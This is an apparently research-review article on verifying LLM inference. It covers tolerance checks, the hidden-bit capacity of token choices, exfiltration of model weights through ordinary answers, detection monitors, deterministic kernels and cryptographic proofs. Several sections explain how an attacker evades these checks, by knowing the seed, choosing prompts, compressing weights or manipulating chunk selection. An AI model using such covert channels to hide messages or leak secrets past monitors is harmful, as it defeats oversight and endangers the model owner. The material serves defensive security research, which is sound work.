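A single altered word is harder to detect, because honest runs also produce occasional high scores. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, one token in 10,000 scored above 1.93. If such tokens occur at random, about one in ten honest 1,000-token answers contains one, so a verifier can't reject an answer for a single score that high. When two tokens are nearly tied, the provider can choose either one and still get a score close to zero.

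## How much hidden information tolerated variation can carry

Wherever a verifier would accept more than one token, the provider can encode a message in its choice of token. A second way to measure how much freedom a tolerance leaves the provider is therefore to count the acceptable tokens at each position and convert the count into bits. A choice among m tokens carries log₂ m bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the provider can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, or 20 bits per 1,000 tokens. It could then send any of 2²⁰ (about a million) different 1,000-token answers without failing the check. With no check, each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry about 17 bits, or 17,000 bits per 1,000 tokens.

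### Leaking weights through ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues apply this measure to a case where the provider is the victim. An attacker has taken over the server that runs a company's closed model and wants to send the weights to an accomplice who poses as a customer. Because weights are very large files, Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the data that can leave such servers. But the cap has to allow answers to real customers, and the attacker can hide data in those. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, roughly estimate that a large company sends out one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights are about the same size. On those figures, the cap alone would delay the theft by about a day.

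The proposed defence is to replay a random sample of the logged answers on an isolated server. The attacker must either stay within the tolerance, which limits how fast they can leak data, or risk detection.

### The likelihood of a token under a fixed seed

Suppose the prompt, the preceding tokens and the seed stay the same, and only honest noise varies from run to run. The fixed-seed likelihood of a token t is the share of these runs in which the sampler would pick it:

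P(t | seed) = Pr[Sample(p, seed) = t],

where p is a set of token probabilities drawn at random from those that honest runs produce. At most positions, one token has a likelihood close to 1. At a near-tie, two tokens share it.

Measuring this directly would take many reruns at every position, so the verifier estimates it. For Gumbel-Max sampling, it starts from the same noisy logits as Token-DiFR and assumes that honest errors in each logit follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. In a simplified form that Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use, a token that trails the winner by Δ has a likelihood of

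Φ(−Δ / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

For example, let s be 1 and let four candidates trail the winner by 0, 0.3, 2 and 3. Their likelihoods are 50%, 42%, 8% and 2%. A threshold of 1% accepts all four, so the server's choice among them can carry two bits. A threshold of 10% accepts two, which allows one bit. A threshold of 45% accepts only the winner, which allows none, but it would also flag an honest server whenever rounding put the second candidate ahead. A stricter threshold therefore reduces the capacity but causes more false alarms.

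### A game with three bounds

Rinberg and colleagues state the problem as a game in which a random string of n bits represents the weights. The attacker's program on the server receives the string and the seed, and writes an answer. If the verifier flags the answer, the attacker loses. Otherwise, an accomplice reads the answer, and the attacker wins if the accomplice reconstructs the whole string. Guessing wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A check is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no attacker's probability of winning exceeds that of guessing by more than ε.

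The most general bound holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. It applies to a verifier that accepts an answer of ℓ tokens if its average surprise is at most τ bits per token, where a token's surprise is −log₂ of its fixed-seed likelihood. Every accepted answer then has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Since probabilities add up to 1, the verifier can accept at most 2^(ℓτ) answers, so an attacker sending an n-bit secret succeeds with probability at most 2^(ℓτ)/2ⁿ. With 1,000 tokens and τ = 0.02, the verifier can accept at most about a million answers, and an attacker sending a 30-bit secret succeeds with probability at most about 1 in 1,000.

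The same theorem also bounds the false positive rate α, but this bound has no practical use. It falls below 1 only if τ exceeds the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 17 bits, and at that threshold the bound on leakage allows any text. α therefore must be measured.

The other two bounds assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed and that the seed is too long to leak within the answer. They also treat the tolerance more simply, assuming that each position independently allows q tokens with probability p and one token otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments.

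One of these bounds allows only slightly more than p·log₂ q bits per token, or 0.02 with these values. It holds only if the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, so the server has to try a continuation to find out where its free choices will be. The number of continuations the server can try must also be limited, because with unlimited time it could search for a text with unusually many free choices. A company could enforce this limit by requiring a minimum output speed.

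The remaining bound assumes that a trusted system releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one, so the server can't look ahead. Rinberg and colleagues call this bound the stronger of the two, but their published formula gives 0.86 bits per token for p = 0.02 and q = 2, which is far weaker than the other bound. The formula appears to assume that a position without a free choice always shows the opposite of what the server wanted, and an accomplice could read such a signal by reversing it. If the position shows either token with equal probability, as the proof describes, the limit falls to about 0.0003 bits per token.

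Real positions are not independent, and an attacker who chooses the prompts may find texts with more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### The capacity they measured

The team generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They tested two Llama models and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For each response, the team added up log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens at each position rather than simulating an attack. The sum is an upper bound on how many hidden bits any attack can carry if it uses only those tokens.

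The likelihood estimate is imperfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score, so a threshold on this score alone would wrongly flag at least that share. The method therefore also uses the token's rank among the verifier's noise-free logits. A token below the likelihood threshold counts as "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and as "dangerous" if it doesn't. With a rank cut-off of 8, a suspicious token counts as three bits and a dangerous one as the full 17.

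On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this check reduced the leakable information to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower. The paper gives the false positive rate both as 10⁻² (1%) and as 10⁻² percent (0.01%). Its plots show the rate in percent, which supports the lower figure, or one honest token in 10,000 wrongly labelled dangerous. Later tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also fit this figure. Their 250 honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B totalled 52,000 tokens, and the results imply that only about four of these answers contained a token labelled dangerous. A rate of 1% would have produced about 500 such tokens.

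For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.5% of the maximum is about 0.086 bits per token, or 86 bits per 1,000 tokens. This is about four times the 20 bits in the simple illustration, probably in part because the verifier has to accept either token at every near-tie, including the many where honest noise doesn't change the choice.

The factor of 200 is relative to a server that can send any token at any position. Such a server would produce gibberish, which a much simpler check would catch. A server whose text must stay statistically normal can send at most as much hidden information as the entropy of that text. In these experiments, the model chose among at most 50 tokens at each position, so the entropy was at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits per token. A reduction to 0.086 bits is therefore a factor of at most about 65.

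A slowdown of 200 turns one day into about seven months, but this depends heavily on the estimates of traffic and model size. Readers of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* suggested between one and ten terabytes for each, which would put the time anywhere from 20 days to more than five years.

### Turning suspicious tokens into an alarm

The 0.5% limit appears to assume that suspicious tokens occur only as often as they do in honest text. An attacker could use them more often, so the limit holds only if the company reacts when their number rises. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

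Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues show that the choice matters by testing a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, the alarm went off for at least 98% of the honest streams. It never went off for an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker's tokens all ranked high enough to be classed as only suspicious. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could send up to 0.12 bits per token, or 0.7% of the maximum. This is above the 0.5% limit, although the two studies may have used different thresholds.

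Their alternative accumulates evidence over whole answers. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and raises it after every answer that contains a mismatch too large for honest noise to cause often. Otherwise, the score falls or stays the same. For example, if at most 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch, the monitor might multiply the score by 5.5 when it finds one and by 0.5 when it doesn't. These factors average at most 1 for an honest server, since 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and software stay like those used for calibration.

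This monitor took a median of 6 to 14 answers to detect the attacker who did not know the seed. An attacker who knew the seed could deviate only at near-ties and was much harder to detect. The table shows the results at the highest rate tested for each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Leak rate, bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
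| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The attacker could hide the most information in the outputs of the two models with the most noise in honest runs. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

### What the bound leaves out

The measure counts only departures from the text that the claimed model should have produced, not the information in that text. A model's intended behaviour can itself reveal a secret, for example if someone trained it to repeat confidential data when asked. The verifier's copy then produces the same tokens, so the answer passes the check and counts as carrying no hidden information, even though it contains the whole secret. The bound also does not cover distillation, in which a customer trains a new model on ordinary answers.

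The server could also send information through something other than its choice of tokens, such as the timing of its messages. Checking logged data afterwards can't detect such signals, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device to remove them from a data centre's traffic. The device would also help ensure that the log includes everything the server sends, which is another of Rinberg and colleagues' assumptions.

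Kezins (2026) later found, in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, that the estimated slowdown fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold when the attacker could choose the prompts. The game also treats the weights as an incompressible random string, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that an attacker could compress them 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. That would cancel most of a 200-fold slowdown.

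### When one bit is enough

A low bit rate protects model weights because they are so large. At 0.03 bits per token, the undetected rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking one uncompressed terabyte would take about a year and a half, even if the attacker used every answer and the answers totaled a terabyte of text a day. But over the 250 answers in the test, the same rate adds up to about 2,100 bits, more than enough for a password or an encryption key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates could slow the theft of weights but "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets".

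Capacity also doesn't measure how much each choice matters. Choosing between "approve" and "reject" takes one bit, the same as choosing between "big" and "large". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for consequential tokens by replacing single words in GPT-3.5's answers with other likely ones and letting the model continue many times. In one question about an actress, the correct name was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, after which the model almost always gave a wrong name. Some of these turning points were ordinary words or punctuation marks. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3.2-3B in which two solutions to a maths problem first differ at a single token, such as a comma, and one then leaves out part of the problem.

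A tolerance allows such a change only where the model's possible answers are nearly tied, so an honest run could have produced the same answer by accident. But a dishonest provider can settle every near-tie in its own favour. A single case gives the verifier almost no evidence of this, though many together might reveal it. If honest noise favours neither outcome and 20 decisions differ from the verifier's, the chance that all 20 differ in the same direction is about one in 500,000.

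## Removing the need for a tolerance

If all honest runs produced the same bits, a verifier could reject every mismatch. Small deliberate changes would no longer pass, and a dishonest provider could no longer settle near-ties in its favour. Controlling or recording everything that affects the rounding would make a replay match exactly. Alternatively, a cryptographic proof that the provider did the calculation correctly could replace the replay.

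### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size. Other users' requests could affect the result only by changing this order, because their numbers never enter the sum. Adding the same numbers in the same order on the same type of chip gives the same bits.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used a single kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention was harder because its sums get longer as the text does. To generate a token after 1,000 earlier ones, a standard kernel divides those tokens into as many equal pieces as it needs to occupy the GPU, such as two pieces of 500 or four of 250. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

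The new attention kernel also processes cached and new tokens the same way, so a token gets the same result in decode as in prefill. A verifier with the same hardware and software can therefore replay a finished text in one pass and expect an exact match. The Feynman prompt, which had produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs, produced the same text in all 1,000 runs with these kernels.

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Gond and colleagues measured a peak speed of 194 trillion operations per second for the new matrix multiplication kernel and 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. The developers of SGLang, another widely used open-source inference engine, reduced the overall slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible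 RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% on one GPU and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the slowdown is avoidable. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and results vary because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent holds constant only the few values that control this choice. On multi-GPU deployments of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engines, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports negligible overhead for batch-invariant decoding with a pair of specialized attention kernels. *CoRun* (2026) mostly keeps the ordinary kernels and pads the batches to repeatable shapes, so that each kernel always adds numbers in the same order.

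### Support in vLLM and SGLang

Batch invariance is still a beta feature in vLLM. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, it works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-120B and several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama 3. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM also fixes the order in which they add their partial results. The fixed order doesn't yet work for tensors whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes, but none of the tested models has such tensors.

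At its launch in September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models, which have no separate experts, on one or two GPUs. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, also gives a configuration for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Users can set a seed for each request to make sampled text repeatable too. With one of the three most common attention backends, the mode can't reuse the KV cache across prompts that begin with the same text.

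### LLM-42

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer. The server generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode and 415 in deterministic mode.

LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them by replaying them on the provider's own server. The replay always processes the same number of tokens, padding with dummy tokens if necessary, so its kernels always sum numbers in the same order. This relies on most kernels treating every position in a batch alike, so that a token's result depends on the size of the batch but not on the token's place in it.

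Suppose the server has confirmed token A, and the fast kernels then generate B, C and D. The check runs A, B, C and D through the model in one pass and computes which token should follow each of them. If it gets B, C, D and E, the server keeps B, C and D and adds E. If it gets B and then X instead of C, the server keeps B, adds X, discards C and D, and continues from X. In both cases, the server overwrites the KV cache entries from the fast kernels with those from the check, because the values may differ slightly even when the tokens match. Users see only confirmed tokens, and every check confirms at least one new token.

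Checking tokens in small windows wastes GPU capacity. The smallest windows take up to 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.05 for a window of 512. But larger windows lead to more regeneration, because a mismatch forces the server to regenerate everything after it in the window. With Llama-3.1-8B, this added 7% to the number of generated tokens for windows of 32 and 46% for windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

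In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than the normal mode. Across eight offline workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 was faster than that mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. In a live service with light traffic, LLM-42 could respond more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode if most requests needed repeatable answers, partly because each check briefly pauses all other requests. LLM-42 also doesn't yet work with speculative decoding.

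LLM-42 makes answers repeatable but doesn't prove to anyone else that they were computed honestly. An outside verifier with the same GPU type and settings could presumably replay only LLM-42's checks and require every token to match.

### Guarantees for one setup

All of these guarantees have conditions. *BlockLock* (2026) limits its guarantee to a single deployment, defined by hardware, software, precision and other settings. An A100, an H100 and a pair of A6000s running one model together count as three deployments. Each can be perfectly repeatable and still produce different results from the other two.

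*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses rounding differences that arise when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes. Its kernels group additions according to a fixed tree, so the rounding is the same for any of these GPU counts. For example, the tree might compute a four-part sum as (a + b) + (c + d). One GPU can do all of this, two GPUs can add one pair each, and four GPUs can hold one part each and combine them in the same pairs.

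A provider can also keep its ordinary kernels and record the conditions under which they ran. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software produced identical bits when runs used the same GPU model, software, quantization format, number of GPUs sharing each layer and batch size. The only exceptions were some integer-quantized models whose kernel added partial results in the order they arrived. Conditions other than batch size rarely change while a server is running, so the provider only has to log the batch size, which is one whole number per step. The tokens in the batch's other requests never affected the result, so a verifier could replace those requests with dummy text.

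Recording the batch size adds almost no work for the provider but makes the verifier's work harder. Ordinary kernels round differently in prefill and decode, so an exact replay has to generate the text step by step with batches of the recorded size. If two batch sizes resolve a near-tie between tokens differently, a dishonest provider could also use whichever size gives the token it prefers and report that size truthfully. Batch-invariant kernels remove this option.

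### Agreement across hardware

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh made an early attempt to get identical training results from different GPUs. They trained models at a higher precision than needed and rounded the intermediate results. Values near a rounding boundary could still round differently, so the trainer recorded which way it had rounded them and the auditor followed the record. This reproduced the training of two small models exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the trainer had to store and share the record.

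Later work on inference avoids such records. *IsoMoE* (2026) describes two approaches: running the same kernels on all hardware and reproducing the GPU's arithmetic on a CPU.

Cooper and colleagues take the first approach with ReproFuse. It builds on LayerCast, an earlier method that stores weights in bf16 but calculates in fp32. LayerCast makes disagreements rare but doesn't rule them out. ReproFuse reads the bf16 weights, expands them to fp32 inside the processor and adds the products in an order that depends only on the shapes of the matrices. It uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard, instead of tensor cores, whose internal rounding differs between chip generations. All seven test multiplications gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100.

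ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It is probably much slower than ordinary bf16 inference, at least in prefill, because tensor cores do most of a GPU's fast matrix arithmetic. Its guarantee covers only the large matrix multiplications, so attention, normalization and sampling could still differ between GPUs.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* takes the second approach. Its emulator runs on a CPU and imitates each rounding step of a particular GPU and kernel, including where tensor cores cut off digits. For functions that NVIDIA's chips approximate in their own way, such as the exponential, it looks up outputs recorded from the hardware. The emulator predicted the results of Qwen3-4B's layers on several NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit. A verifier could therefore check inference run on an H100 without owning one, though CPU replay is slow and every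 new chip or kernel must be modeled separately. The rounding errors are also evidence of which hardware and software the provider used.

### Proofs cover a fixed-point model

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't need the weights. Most proof systems express the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Floating-point rounding is awkward to express this way, so developers usually convert the model to fixed point, which represents every number as a whole number of small, equal steps. With steps of 1/4,096, for example, 0.37 rounds to 1,516 steps. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so the conversion removes honest noise from the sums.

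Converting a model to fixed-point arithmetic, however, changes its outputs. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that an early conversion of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, produced nonsense because it kept only 12 bits for the vector that passes from layer to layer. Using about 24 bits made the model usable again. This version agreed with the fp32 original on the most probable token at about 85% of 334,705 positions in Wikipedia text, and wrote the same eight-token continuation in 5 of 16 short tests. By comparison, the 4-bit models in the Token-DiFR tests chose the verifier's token at 92–93% of positions, though those tests used other models and texts.

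A provider could serve the fixed-point model itself, so that the proof covers the answer the user receives. But whole-number inference is inefficient on current GPUs, and converting TinyLlama to fixed point raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 8.5%. If the provider serves the floating-point model and proves the fixed-point one, the proof shows what a similar model would have computed, and the verifier needs a tolerance for the difference between the two models.

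### Proving a distance instead of a match

*IMMACULATE* allows the two calculations to differ but requires the provider to prove by how much. While answering, the provider commits to a record of its logits, or of its leading candidates. If an auditor selects the request, a trusted program recomputes the logits from the claimed weights at full precision and reports how far the recorded logits are from the recomputed ones. The program uses the provider's tokens, as in an ordinary replay, and also the provider's choices of experts.

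The difference between the two sets of logits at each position has two parts:

ℓ(served) − ℓ\*(claimed weights) = [ℓ\*(served weights) − ℓ\*(claimed weights)] + η.

Here ℓ\* is the logits that a set of weights would give in exact arithmetic, and η is the numerical error of the provider's run. The term in brackets is the effect of changing the model, which is zero if the provider used the claimed weights. For example, if the claimed model would give a token a logit of 10.00, but the provider runs a smaller model that would give it 9.20, and rounding adds 0.03, the auditor sees a difference of −0.77, of which −0.80 comes from the substitution and 0.03 from rounding.

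The auditor sees only the total, so it has to infer the cause from many positions. According to *IMMACULATE*, a different model shifts the logits systematically, while lower precision scatters them more widely around the right values. The distinction is less clear for quantized weights, because rounding the weights also changes the model.

For LLaMA3-70B, the test measured the distance between the two distributions as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. This distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions for honest bf16 runs, 1.7% for FP8 and 11% for a substituted 8-billion-parameter model. Honest runs reach the same distances, but much less often, so *IMMACULATE* still needs a threshold. The proof guarantees that the provider reports the distance correctly, but it doesn't show whether a small distance was deliberate.

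The trusted program in these experiments ran in fp32 inside a trusted execution environment on a CPU, not as a cryptographic proof, and took 400 to 900 times as long as the original GPU inference. The design keeps the total computation manageable by auditing only a few requests, chosen at random and indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Recording the data for every request reduced throughput by at most 1%.

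The proposed schedule audits 3,000 requests a day and rejects the provider if at least four exceed the threshold. An honest provider has less than a one in ten million chance of failing on any given day. A provider that quantizes a tenth of its requests has at least a 30% chance of failing each day, so its chance of passing every day for a month is at most about 2 in 100,000. The audits would take 0.1% to 0.3% as much running time as the inference at a billion requests a day, but more running time than the inference at a million requests a day.

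The schedule works against a provider that cheats regularly to save money, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered answer.

### Proving part of a 70-billion-parameter model

*Seal, Then Sample* instead saves work within a single request. It divides the model into chunks, and the provider commits to the values at every chunk boundary before learning which chunks it must prove. The provider always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer, and a random selection of the others. For TinyLlama, proving all 47 chunks took 21 minutes, while proving seven took under five.

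In the largest test, Llama-2-70B was split into 163 chunks, and the provider proved the first, the last and three others. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to verify, and the verifier didn't need the weights. But the provider first had to run the fixed-point model on a CPU, which took 13.5 hours for a sequence of at most eight tokens. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, though a provider would do this only once.

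Longer or more numerous requests would not increase proving time proportionally, because most of the work depends on the weights. For TinyLlama, a single proof covering 12 short requests took 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one request. However, the 12 requests share the same random selection of chunks, so the verifier gets only one chance to catch a cheat.

In the 70B test, 158 chunks remained unproved. If one chunk other than the first or last is wrong, the random selection has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of including it. In principle, a provider could invent the hidden states that enter the last chunk, calculate that chunk correctly and return a different answer. Only the chunk before it would be wrong. It would take 160 audits to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that did this repeatedly. Even if every request were audited, the penalty would have to exceed 53.7 times the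 gain from cheating to deter it.

The random selection also has to come from outside the provider. If the provider derives it from its own commitment, it can alter the commitment until the selection misses the incorrect chunk. In the 70B setup, this would take 1.02 attempts on average, and one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a test with the much smaller GPT-2. The protocol can accept outside randomness, but the speed measurements didn't use it.

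Proving every chunk would remove the risk of missing one, but the 70B test didn't attempt this. Even proving every chunk would leave a small tolerance, because a range of values satisfies the normalization equations. *Seal, Then Sample* doesn't establish that every value in this range leads to the same tokens.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Exact replay | Tolerance check | Cryptographic proof |
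|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost | 4–17% more time per token with Detent, or a log of batch sizes | None for a seeded check, or a few bytes per token for a fingerprint | About 14 hours for up to eight tokens from a 70B model, with 5 of 163 chunks proved |
| Verifier's cost | One prefill pass with batch-invariant kernels, or a slower step-by-step replay with logged batch sizes | One prefill pass | 46 seconds on a CPU for the same 70B proof |
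| Verifier needs the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware freedom | Usually one GPU type, parallel layout and software version | Any setup the calibration covers | Any hardware that can run the fixed-point model |
| Room for manipulation | None in the calculation once the setup and seed are fixed | Near-ties and other changes within the tolerance | Unproved chunks, and any gap between the proved and served models |

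For an open-weight model, exact replay with batch-invariant kernels now looks better than a tolerance check if the provider and verifier can agree on one setup. The main argument against exact replay was the slowdown, which Detent has reduced to a few percent in some cases. Exact replay takes the verifier no more compute than a tolerance check, and it leaves no tolerance within which a provider could hide deliberate changes to the calculation.

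Most customers can't choose their provider's hardware, though. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use different GPUs and software, because honest providers can then give different answers and a verifier has to accept each of them. A provider could offer exact replay on one documented setup and a calibrated tolerance on its other setups.

Proofs have the clearest advantage for closed models, whose owners won't give a verifier the weights, but proofs are currently far too slow for ordinary use at this scale. Auditing a few requests inside a trusted execution environment, as *IMMACULATE* does, is much closer to practical, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and still needs a tolerance.
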